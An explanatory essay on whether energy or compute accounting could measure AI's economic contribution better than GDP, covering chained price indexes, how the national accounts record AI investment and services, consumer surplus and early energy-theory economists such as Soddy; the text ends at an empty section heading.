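# Can Energy and Compute Accounting Measure AI's Economic Contribution Better than GDP?

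## What GDP, energy and compute each count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Governments, central banks and investors use it as their main measure of an economy's size and growth. Two alternatives add up physical quantities instead of dollars. Energy accounting counts the energy that production consumes, and compute accounting counts the computation that machines perform. The idea of energy accounting is about a century old. Compute accounting is recent, and interest in it comes almost entirely from the growth of artificial intelligence (AI).

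That growth looks very different in dollars than in computing capacity. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the US economy grew at an annualized rate, after inflation, of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth averaged about 2 percent over those four quarters. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. The economists Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, describe the mismatch as "two economies, one set of statistics". GDP does include investment in AI, and Brown attributes part of the strong third quarter to spending on the AI buildout. But Korinek and McKelvey argue that GDP barely registers AI's effect in the firms that use it. Whether a count of chips or kilowatt-hours would capture AI's contribution better depends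 on what each measure includes.

### GDP as value added

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the American figures, which date back to the Great Depression. According to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2019), policymakers in the early 1930s had only fragmentary and sometimes conflicting data, so the Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income. The Senate received the first estimates in 1934. Planners in the Second World War needed to know what the economy could produce as well as what people earned, and estimates of spending by category followed in 1942.

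BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines GDP in two ways that give the same total. GDP is the value of final goods and services, and it is also value added, which is the value of everything producers make less the value of what they use up in making it.

An imaginary economy has five firms. A chipmaker, which buys nothing from anyone, sells $100 of chips to a data center. A power company sells the data center $10 of electricity. The data center rents computing time to an AI company for $60, the AI company sells a research service to a law firm for $90, and the law firm sells legal services to households for $300.

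| Firm | Sells | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Chips | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Power company | Electricity | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Data center | Computing time | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| AI company | Research service | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| Law firm | Legal work | $300 | $90 | $210 |
| Total | | $560 | $160 | $400 |

Sales total $560, but that figure counts the electricity four times, once on its own and again in the prices of the computing time, the research service and the legal work. Value added removes this repetition. BEA defines it as a producer's gross output (roughly its sales) minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up in production. The remainder pays wages, taxes and profit. The five firms' value added totals $400, which equals final spending of $300 by households on legal work and $100 by the data center on chips.

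Accountants count chips as final goods because they last for years, which makes their purchase an investment. GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on such equipment. Electricity and legal research services are used up in making the product, so they count as intermediate inputs. The $90 research service therefore has no line of its own in final spending and is included in the $300 that households pay the law firm. Most AI output is counted this way in the national accounts today.

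### Real output, deflators and quality

The $400 is nominal GDP, which is output valued at the prices of the time. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Statisticians usually calculate it by deflation, which means dividing spending by a price index called the deflator. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), spending is $14 and the price index is 112 (with the reference year set to 100), so real output is $12.50.

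Separating changes in price from changes in quantity is easy for one product but harder when the prices of different products change at different rates. Suppose an economy makes only haircuts and AI-written reports. In year 1 it sells 90 haircuts at $10 each and 100 reports at $1 each, for a total of $1,000. In year 2, haircut sales and prices stay the same, the price of a report falls 90 percent to 10 cents, and people buy ten times as many reports. Total spending is still $1,000, so nominal growth is zero.

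How much did real output grow? At year 1 prices, the year 2 output is worth $1,900, and growth is 90 percent. At year 2 prices, the year 1 output would have been worth $910 and the year 2 output is worth $1,000, so growth is 9.9 percent. Both answers are arithmetically correct. The first is a Laspeyres index, the second a Paasche index, and since 1996 BEA has used the geometric mean of the two, the Fisher index. With p for prices, q for quantities and the subscripts for the two years:

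Fisher quantity index = √[(Σp₁q₂ / Σp₁q₁) × (Σp₂q₂ / Σp₂q₁)]

Here that is √(1.900 × 1.099), or 1.445, which means growth of 44.5 percent. BEA then chains the results by calculating growth between each pair of neighboring years and multiplying these links together. Chaining matters a good deal when a price is falling fast. If the same 90 percent fall takes two years in equal proportional steps, with spending on reports steady at $100, each link shows growth of 14.3 percent and the chain shows 30.5 percent. That is 14 points less growth between the same start and end points, because the extra reports are valued at more recent, lower prices.

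The falling price of computers forced statisticians to make this change. Until then, BEA had valued output in every year at the prices of a single base year, and each time it moved the base year forward it had to revise past growth rates. *Chain-weighting* (Steindel 1995), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explained the switch with an example economy that produces potato chips and computers. Every five years, the price of computers halves and the number produced doubles. From 1977 to 1992, this economy grows 253 percent at 1977 prices and 53 percent at 1992 prices. A simplified chained measure gives 108 percent.

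BEA also publishes chained figures as dollar amounts. It warns that these chained-dollar levels overstate the importance to growth of goods with rapidly rising output and sharply falling prices, such as computers. It recommends current dollars for calculating shares of the economy.

All of this assumes that a report in year 2 is the same product as a report in year 1. When a product improves, the price index has to separate a higher price from a better product, a correction called quality adjustment. If a $30,000 chip is replaced by a $40,000 chip that does twice the work, the sticker price rises by a third, but the price per unit of work falls by a third. The traditional method tracks exactly the same variety from one period to the next, which works for standardized goods but less well for goods that change quickly. For those, statisticians may use hedonic methods, which estimate by regression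 how much each characteristic adds to a product's price. Official indexes for fast-moving technology rarely fall by more than 20 to 30 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey put the fall for AI output at about 94 percent a year, so the 90 percent in the haircut example is more realistic than it may seem.

### Joules, chips and tokens

Physical accounting measures energy in joules and power, the rate of energy use, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is also a unit of energy, equal to 3.6 million joules, the amount a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour. The energy a one-gigawatt data center uses therefore depends on how long it runs. At full load for a year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, less than a microwave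 uses in ten seconds. An average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day.

Compute is the amount of computation that machines perform or could perform. Its smallest unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. On Ostrovsky's figures, training, the computation that builds a model, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP for a recent leading model, and a chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴. One final training run therefore uses as much compute as about a trillion replies. Running the model for users is called inference. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes training as a burst and inference as a flow. The split of total compute between the two is poorly known, and Korinek and McKelvey assume it is even. The split matters because the accounts treat training as investment, like the chips in the five-firm economy, and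 most inference as something that other firms buy and use up.

Companies rent compute by the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip that does three times the work of Nvidia's H100 counts as three. Epoch AI's worldwide count passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and those chips require more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The conversion is rough, and Korinek and McKelvey caution that comparing chips only by how much arithmetic they do understates newer ones, which also have more memory and faster connections.

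AI models use energy and compute to produce tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads or writes. Tokens are the usual unit of billing, and in English one is typically three or four characters. Litowitz and colleagues use a mid-range estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per output token, which makes two million tokens per kilowatt-hour. Their estimates range from about half a million tokens per kilowatt-hour for large models to ten million for small ones.

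Joules can be converted to FLOP, and FLOP to tokens, but both conversion rates change quickly. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a bit more than ninefold. Over the same two years, the fleet grew seventeenfold in H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), because its chips became more efficient. Software changes the rates further. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy use per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year.

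Converting any of these units to dollars requires a market price. Korinek and McKelvey, for example, start from the electricity that data centers use, calculate how many hours of each type of chip it could power, and multiply those hours by the market price of renting the chips.

### Measure, indicator and trigger

Whether compute is better than GDP depends on what the number is used for. A number can serve as a measure of how much something is worth, an indicator that an activity is rising or falling, or a trigger for a legal duty or a tax.

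A clinical thermometer shows how different these jobs can be. A reading of 39.5°C is a good sign of infection, and a fall over the next few days is a good sign of recovery. But temperature doesn't measure health, since some grave illnesses cause no fever, and a hospital couldn't work out what its treatment was worth by adding up its patients' temperatures. A school can still send home every child above 38°C, and the rule works because anyone can check the reading in a minute.

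National accountants rely on the same distinction. Their annual data are more complete than their quarterly data, so BEA uses many quarterly series only for their movements and takes the level from the annual source. In its worked example, a component is $200 when an indicator series rises from 25 to 30. BEA raises the component by the same 20 percent, to $240, and later scales the whole year to fit an annual figure. It does not matter what the indicator measures, as long as it moves with the component BEA is estimating.

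To be a better measure than GDP, compute would have to reflect what people gain from different goods and services more closely than market prices do. This is hard because a token count doesn't distinguish a million tokens of spam from a million tokens that uncover a fault in a hospital's software. Prices may miss the difference too, if both customers pay the same rate, but a price is at least evidence that the buyer thought the output was worth that much. A compute measure would also need some way to combine tokens and haircuts into one total.

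The test for an indicator is easier to pass. It has to move with AI activity, and it helps if it is available before GDP or needs less revision. GDP growth estimates can change noticeably after they are published. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, while BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at 2.2 percent. An opinion column in Gulf Times (2025) calls GDP growth, at best, a lagging indicator of structural change, since steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics. A physical indicator risks drifting out of line with AI activity because the energy used per token changes from year to year.

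A compute threshold used as a regulatory trigger should be compared with measures such as revenue or the number of users, because no regulator could write a rule around one company's share of GDP. (Value added can be measured for single firms, and value-added taxes are based on it.) A good trigger is easy to check, hard to evade, and catches few of the wrong cases. It can meet these criteria without measuring economic value. A tax, however, needs a good count of what it taxes, and Korinek and McKelvey point out that finance ministries cannot yet use official statistics to work out how much a tax on compute would raise.

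## What GDP records of AI and what it misses

Finance ministries lack an official figure for AI's contribution to GDP because the national accounts have no line for AI. BEA builds GDP from supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and buys across thousands of product categories. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, note that the tables have separate entries for three types of powered circular saw blade but none for AI alone. The tables count AI chips under semiconductors, models under software, and the work of inventing models under research and development, along with products unrelated to AI.

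For activities that cut across categories like this, BEA sometimes builds a satellite account, an official table that covers one activity in detail without changing GDP. It picks the relevant product categories, estimates how much of each belongs to the activity, and calculates the value added by industry. Using this method, BEA estimated that the marine economy was 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10 percent. Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, expect that an AI account would need outside data, such as chipmakers' financial reports, to estimate AI's share of each category. In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy before the end of the year. Britain's Office for National Statistics describes a similar plan in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. For now,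 economists have to trace AI through the ordinary accounts.

### Data centers and imported chips

Investment is by far the largest channel. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centers and their computing and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

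Much less of this spending ends up in GDP, because most of the equipment is imported. When a cloud company installs a $30,000 server made in Taiwan, accountants add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 as imports, so the net effect is zero. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment, and doesn't mean that the import made the country poorer. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares BEA's revised figures for computer and software investment with those for imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and finds that their contributions to growth nearly cancelled in the third quarter of 2026.

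Furman estimated the net effect of the data center buildout with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy. He compared the actual economy with one in which data center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending rose above that trend in mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that imports made up 75 percent of the excess (about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction), which leaves about a third of a percent of GDP for American producers. In the model, the buildout similarly adds about 0.3 percent to GDP and lowers the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Including the stock market gains that came with the boom, which increase demand, raises these effects to 0.6 percent of GDP and 0.3 percentage point of unemployment.

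These are total effects on the level of GDP since 2024, not additions to each year's growth. They cover only the demand side, because Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, the signs of which he calls "debatable and not large". He warns that the results come from a single model, and that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the effect smaller.

Some published estimates are larger, mostly because they treat imports differently. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's earlier calculation that the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centers and information processing technology. Furman's calculation removed that investment but not the matching imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli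 and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, found that investment in computers rose at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, but that it added much less to GDP growth than those rates suggest once imported hardware was removed. In 2026, *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the asset manager Apollo, still attributed about 65 percent of growth over three quarters to AI investment. Software and computers are the largest categories in that estimate, and both include many products with no AI in them.

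In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) at the Federal Reserve add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computer equipment. AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but the net figure swings widely from quarter to quarter. When imports jumped, they offset much of that quarter's investment.

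### Sales of AI services

Once a data center is running, its effect on GDP depends on who buys its output. A household's chatbot subscription counts in full as consumer spending, and sales to the government and to foreign customers also count in full. A firm's subscription is an intermediate input. In the five-firm economy, the law firm's $90 research service was already part of the $300 that households paid for legal work. If the service lets the firm take on more cases, the gain appears as legal output, and nothing in the accounts connects it to AI.

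Most AI sales are of this second type. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Software Eating the World?* that worldwide revenue from AI software and services was $72 billion in 2025, against $180 billion for AI chips. Of the $72 billion, $19 billion was for applications such as chatbots and coding assistants, which both households and firms buy. The rest was for developers' access to models, software tools and rented computing, and almost all of the buyers were businesses. So even if American households had bought every AI application sold in the world that year, their spending would have been less than 0.1% of US GDP.

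Revenue has grown quickly since. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output (its sales, not its value added). Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, get a much larger figure for "AI GDP", about $250 billion in 2025, by treating the AI sector as if it were a separate country. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that services from the new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as investment has so far. That would require the data centers to stay busy, rental prices to hold up, and enough customers to be final users at home or abroad.

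Free use of a chatbot involves no payment, so GDP includes nothing for the benefit to the user.

### Price indexes that miss quality

No official price index tracks AI services. Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental one from 21 releases of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. For each model, they averaged the prices of input and output tokens at launch. This average fell from $45 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to $21 for the leading models of March 2026. The fitted trend is a decline of 24.5 percent a year. They then divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The adjusted price falls 38.5 percent a year, so a plain index of token prices would miss about 14 percentage points of the annual decline.

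This is a proof of concept, and the numbers are imprecise. The trend rests on 19 of the releases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the unadjusted price runs from a fall of 46 percent a year to a rise of 6 percent. The division is also questionable because Epoch AI set the scale of its index by placing one model at 130 and another at 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and there is no particular reason to treat the second model as worth 15 percent more per token. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of a 94 percent annual fall shows how much results can differ between reasonable methods.

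The effect on GDP depends on who buys the AI. For final purchases, the error in real growth is roughly the product's share of GDP multiplied by the error in its price index. If households, governments and foreigners bought AI services worth 0.1 percent of GDP, a 14-point error would lower measured growth by about 0.014 percentage point. If the true price fell 94 percent while the official index fell 20 percent, the error would be about a quarter of a point, which is large for such a small product.

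When businesses buy AI services, errors in the price index distort the figures for each industry but mostly cancel out in total GDP. If prices fell faster than the index shows, AI companies produced more than the statistics record, but their customers also used more inputs, by the same amount. The same happens with imported chips, since a better price index would raise real investment and real imports together.

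The harder problem is measuring the prices of what AI's customers sell. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue, so a fall in prices can distort measured output. If a law firm charges half as much for a contract and the price index for legal services misses the change, the accounts will record half as much output for the same work. The accounts can also record quality improvements as inflation. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features, and a correct quality adjustment would remove that part of the increase.

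### Cloud services and rented capital

National accountants treat a software license that a firm uses for several years as an investment, which adds to GDP. If the firm instead pays for the same software by the month or by the token, they usually treat the payment as an intermediate input, even though the software does the same work. The move to the cloud has shifted much spending from investment to intermediate inputs.

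Bontadini and colleagues argue that a firm paying for AI by use is in effect renting capital. They treat its bill as a rental price multiplied by the quantity of "shadow" capital, which the provider owns and the customer uses. Under the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for compiling GDP, a software license of a year or more is the customer's asset even when the software runs in the cloud. A long contract for dedicated hardware can also count as the customer's investment if the customer bears the operating risk. But ordinary pay-per-use access to AI models is still an intermediate input.

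The cloud provider's value added already includes these fees, so adding all of them to GDP would count them twice. Treating them as rent on capital would move income from the provider's industry to the customer's and leave the total about the same. GDP is too low, however, when a firm uses cloud services to build something durable, such as a customized model, and the accounts treat the cost as a current expense instead of investment. The size of this spending is hard to estimate because cloud invoices don't list it separately from everyday use.

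The main cost of the cloud problem is that it hides where AI is in use. Bontadini and colleagues propose two diagnostics for AI's spread through the economy, the share of income that goes to AI capital and the rate at which its rental price falls. A standard model of production links them:

ln(s_K / s_L) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w / r)

Here s_K and s_L are the shares of income going to AI capital and to labor, w is the wage, and r is the rental price of AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms substitute between AI capital and labor. Cheaper AI raises AI's share of income if σ is above 1, because firms buy so much more of it, and lowers that share if σ is below 1.

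Using data for nine industries in twelve countries, one study estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.54 between capital and labor and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. The data end in 2019, before generative AI, so the values may have changed. If they still hold, AI could spread widely while its share of income shrank, so a small share would not show that AI was little used. AI's price is therefore a more direct indicator, though it depends on a quality adjustment that nobody has settled.

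How cloud spending is counted also affects software's measured share of income. In the US, that share has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. When Bontadini and colleagues count other industries' cloud bills as capital income, the gap between those industries and software producers narrows appreciably. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, so the adjustment overstates the part due to AI.

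### Free use and consumer surplus

Economists value free chatbots in two ways, the first of which stays close to the logic of GDP. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* describes a working paper by Jon Samuels, Rachel Soloveichik and Leonard Nakamura, who treat free content as barter and add it to the accounts. This raises real GDP growth by 0.22 percentage point a year between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 point a year between 1995 and 2022. The figures cover all content that advertising or marketing pays for, including television and websites. Samuels, Soloveichik and Nakamura think AI is probably the reason for the jump after 2022, which would put its contribution at about 0.13 point a year.

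The second approach measures consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues use it in GDP-B, a proposed companion to GDP that counts benefits. They offer people money to give up a service for a period, and enforce some of the choices so that the answers have consequences. Counting Facebook's benefits this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage point a year to US growth. In 2025 Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI. About 82 million American adults used it, and on average they wanted around $98 to give it up for a month, which implies a total consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

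GDP leaves out consumer surplus on paid products too, so that $97 billion does not represent an equal gap in GDP. A household that pays $40 a month for water would pay far more before going without it, but GDP includes only the $40. Adding the surplus from chatbots but not from water would make AI look more important than it is. GDP-B is better suited to tracking how the benefits of a service change over time, or to comparing one free service with another.

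### The productivity J-curve

Some of the gains from AI may arrive late as well as being hard to measure. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it has to retrain staff, redesign its processes and write new software. Most of this work is not recorded as investment in the accounts, so in the early years the firm's employees seem less productive than they are. Later the firm benefits from assets that the accounts don't include, and its productivity seems to grow faster than it does. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. They estimated that adjusting for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software raises the level of US total factor productivity (output relative to all labor and capital used) at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official measure.

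It is unclear whether AI is now at the bottom of such a curve. Measured US productivity has picked up, but economists disagree about why. Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small and that most of the pickup reflects changes from before generative AI spread. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a version of total factor productivity that excludes gains from working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. The economist Imas reads the evidence differently in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* He had written that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in the aggregate data, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

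This dispute is hard to settle because the J-curve and the view that AI isn't doing much both predict weak productivity growth early on. One way to tell them apart is to look for the hidden investment. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI adoption is widespread but shallow. Measured gains lag the gains that executives perceive, as the J-curve would predict. But firms that use a technology only lightly have probably not spent much on reorganizing around it, so the amount of this investment missing from the accounts is probably still small.

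### Dark output

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* defines dark output as value from AI that official statistics miss or badly distort. It divides dark output into work that AI takes over from people and new work that nobody would have paid a person to do. SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers in and around the chip and AI industries, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The best-known number in SemiAnalysis's analysis, $1.5 trillion, is the labor cost of tasks that current AI could substantially automate or assist with. SemiAnalysis describes it as "exposed labor, not missing output", and says that most of its evidence so far is of AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

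One of SemiAnalysis's main examples is mistaken. A firm used to pay an outside provider $10,000 for an HR service and now does the work itself with $10 of tokens. SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate input, so GDP never counted it separately from the firm's product. If the firm charges its customers the same as before, the $9,990 it saves becomes part of its value added, and GDP doesn't change. If competition forces the firm to lower its prices, nominal GDP falls, but so does the deflator, and real GDP is unaffected as long as the price index for the firm's product is accurate.

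The argument is much stronger for households. SemiAnalysis says the price of a basic will has fallen from $400 to $150 over 30 years, and that AI can now draft one for 50 cents. A family that switches from a lawyer to a chatbot spends $149.50 less for the same will. The price index for legal services does not fall, because statisticians survey lawyers, whose prices have not changed. Real GDP therefore drops even though no output was lost. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common such switches are.

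New work is harder to value. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2, so people order one before every project. Each extra review is worth at least $2 to the buyer but less than $2,000, or the buyer would have paid for it before. Valuing the extra reviews at the old price would overstate the gain.

### The earlier debate over the internet

Economists argued about a similar problem a decade ago. US productivity growth slowed after 2004, as smartphones, search engines and social networks spread, and some suspected that statisticians were missing the gains. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found that official price indexes did understate improvements in computer hardware. But the understatement was also significant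 before 2004, when American factories made more of the hardware. Correcting it therefore added more to growth in the earlier period and made the slowdown in labor productivity look larger.

Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by estimating how much output GDP would have to be missing to explain the productivity slowdown. Without the slowdown, US GDP in 2015 would have been around $3 trillion higher, and the largest available estimate of the consumer surplus from internet-related technology was less than a third of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no worse where people used or produced more digital technology. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good home internet, but these gains were too small to account for the slowdown.

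Syverson's size test is useful for AI, and the gaps that have been quantified look modest by that standard. Even the barter estimate, which covers far more than AI, reduces the recent growth slowdown without reversing it. But the comparison is limited because Syverson was explaining a shortfall that had already happened, and AI services are growing much faster than most earlier digital products did. An error that is harmless at 0.1 percent of GDP would be serious if it grew to 2 percent.

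Economists also disagree about whether these gains belong in GDP at all. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf argued that the benefits of search engines and social networks are mostly nonmarket, because they help people get more out of their own time rather than making businesses more productive. Nadim Ahmad and Paul Schreyer of the OECD argued in 2016 that GDP's framework could cope with digital products, and that the practical problems lay largely in measuring prices. On this view, statisticians should fix the price indexes and report welfare separately. GDP would then remain useful to the people who rely on it, since a government can't tax the pleasure someone gets from a free chatbot. Brookings has published a proposal along these lines. It begins with an index of how heavily each sector and region uses generative AI, followed by reformed national and satellite accounts that would also cover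 household time. A strict division between GDP and welfare can still miss gains such as a will that a family drafts for itself, which would not appear in a survey of lawyers' prices or a total of consumer spending.

### Why chained growth can stay modest

Suppose statisticians solved all of these problems. Real GDP growth could still stay modest during an enormous technical change, because of the way chaining works. John Wentworth made this argument in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, and the economist Philip Trammell has made it as well. Over a short period, growth in chained GDP is approximately the average growth of all products, weighted by their shares of spending:

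growth in real GDP ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

Here s is a product's share of spending and g is its growth rate. When a product becomes very cheap and people don't buy enough extra to keep total spending on it steady, s shrinks, and further growth in that product has little effect on the average.

The economy of haircuts and AI-written reports shows how quickly this can happen. People buy 90 haircuts every year at $10 each. The number of reports sold rises tenfold every year, but this time the price of a report falls 99 percent a year instead of 90 percent.

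| Year | Reports sold | Price per report | Spending on reports | Growth in chained GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 | $100 | |
| 2 | 1,000 | $0.01 | $10 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 10,000 | $0.0001 | $1 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 100,000 | $0.000001 | $0.10 | 0.5% |

GDP growth falls from 38.5 percent to 0.5 percent, even though the output of reports grows as fast in the last year as in the first. A count of reports would show a thousandfold increase over the period. Wentworth concluded that GDP growth curves mostly reflect the goods that technology has changed least, which are haircuts in this economy.

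By year 4 a report sells for a ten-thousandth of a cent, so buyers gain almost nothing from one more, and low GDP growth reflects this accurately. But GDP is a poor signal of AI takeoff, because the growth rate could fall while the technology advances at full speed.

The result depends on how much more people buy as the price drops. In the earlier version of this economy, sales rose just enough to keep spending on reports at $100, and chained growth would continue at 44.5 percent for as long as that lasted. If sales rose by more, reports' share of spending would increase and growth would speed up. The result also depends on something remaining scarce. If robots learned to cut hair, the price of haircuts would fall and their output could grow too. GDP growth would then stay low only if some other product became the bottleneck.

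## Energy as money: Soddy and the Technocracy movement

Most of GDP's difficulties with AI come from prices, which can fall too fast for statisticians to follow and, for free services, don't exist. A joule is always the same size, and since the nineteenth century some scientists and engineers have wanted to keep economic accounts in energy instead of money. Many of these proposals rest on the energy theory of value, the claim that the energy needed to produce a thing determines, or should determine, its worth. In the 1930s an American movement called Technocracy proposed replacing the dollar with energy certificates.

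### Podolinsky and the first objections

Sergei Podolinsky, a Ukrainian doctor and socialist, tried to connect labor to energy in a series of articles between 1880 and 1883. He argued that work is useful when it increases the solar energy stored on Earth, as farming does by growing crops that capture sunlight. Foster and Burkett (2004), in *Ecological Economics and Classical Marxism*, set out his main calculation. The human body turns about a fifth of the energy it consumes into muscular work. After allowing for the other needs of civilized life, Podolinsky put the figure nearer a tenth. Each unit of muscular work must therefore secure about ten units of energy for the population to survive.

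Podolinsky sent a draft to Karl Marx, who copied out about 1,800 words of extracts. Marx's reply is lost, but letters from his collaborator Friedrich Engels survive. In *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1882*, Engels accepted that labor can keep solar energy on Earth for longer, but rejected Podolinsky's economic conclusions. He argued that a worker who eats 10,000 units of heat a day may capture 5,000 new units or a million, depending on the tools available, so the energy in the food doesn't determine the output. He thought the calculation was impossible in industry because nobody could work out the energy value of a hammer or a needle, and he concluded that it was "absolutely impossible to try and express economic relations in physical magnitudes".

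Engels was too pessimistic about measurement, since engineers can now estimate the energy that goes into a needle. But in 1909 the sociologist Max Weber gave a reason to doubt that the energy used to make something indicates its worth. Martinez-Alier (1986), in *Energy-related Issues in Early Economic Literature*, describes Weber's reply to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who believed that culture advances as people convert energy more efficiently. Weber pointed out that weaving cloth by hand takes less energy than weaving it by machine, so the power loom was a step backward by Ostwald's standard.

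### Soddy on wealth and debt

Frederick Soddy, an Oxford chemist who won the 1921 Nobel Prize, applied physics to money. Soddy (1933), in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt*, first published in 1926, separates wealth, which is physical, from debt, which is only a claim on wealth. Pigs are wealth, for example, but a debt of two pigs is a negative quantity that nobody can see. Wealth obeys the laws of thermodynamics, so food rots, machines wear out, and replacing them takes more energy. Debt follows only the laws of mathematics, so it can grow forever.

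At 5 percent compound interest, a debt of £100 doubles about every 14 years and exceeds £13,000 after a century. A £100 barn that loses 5 percent of its value each year is worth 59 pence after the same period. Soddy thought no society could honor such debts indefinitely. P2P Foundation's *Frederick Soddy’s Contribution to the Ecological Economics of Money* quotes him in 1922 calling compound interest "an absurd human convention" and contrasting it with the natural decay of wealth.

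Soddy was just as skeptical of capital, which he regarded as wealth that a nation has already used up. His example was the American oil industry, whose 100,000 miles of pipeline permanently held three-quarters of a billion gallons of oil. Any oil that came out had to be replaced, so the country could never burn the amount needed to keep the pipes full. An investor can sell a share in the pipeline, but the nation can't turn the pipeline back into goods it can consume.

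The argument is a good warning that financial claims can grow faster than the output needed to meet them, but it doesn't show that interest is impossible. Debt doesn't compound when lenders spend the interest they receive, as most do, and bankruptcy and inflation cancel many of the debts that do compound. Output can also grow without a matching increase in energy. Soddy himself listed discovery, natural energy and human diligence as the three ingredients of wealth, and he thought a single discovery could change production permanently.

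Soddy didn't want energy to serve as money, although he called his view an energy theory of wealth. He wrote that it was "difficult or impossible" to find a physical measure that would work for every kind of wealth. He proposed to stop private banks from creating money and have a national authority issue it at whatever rate kept a price index constant. He knew of the Technocrats' energy certificates only at second hand and admitted that he didn't understand them.

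### How the energy certificates would work

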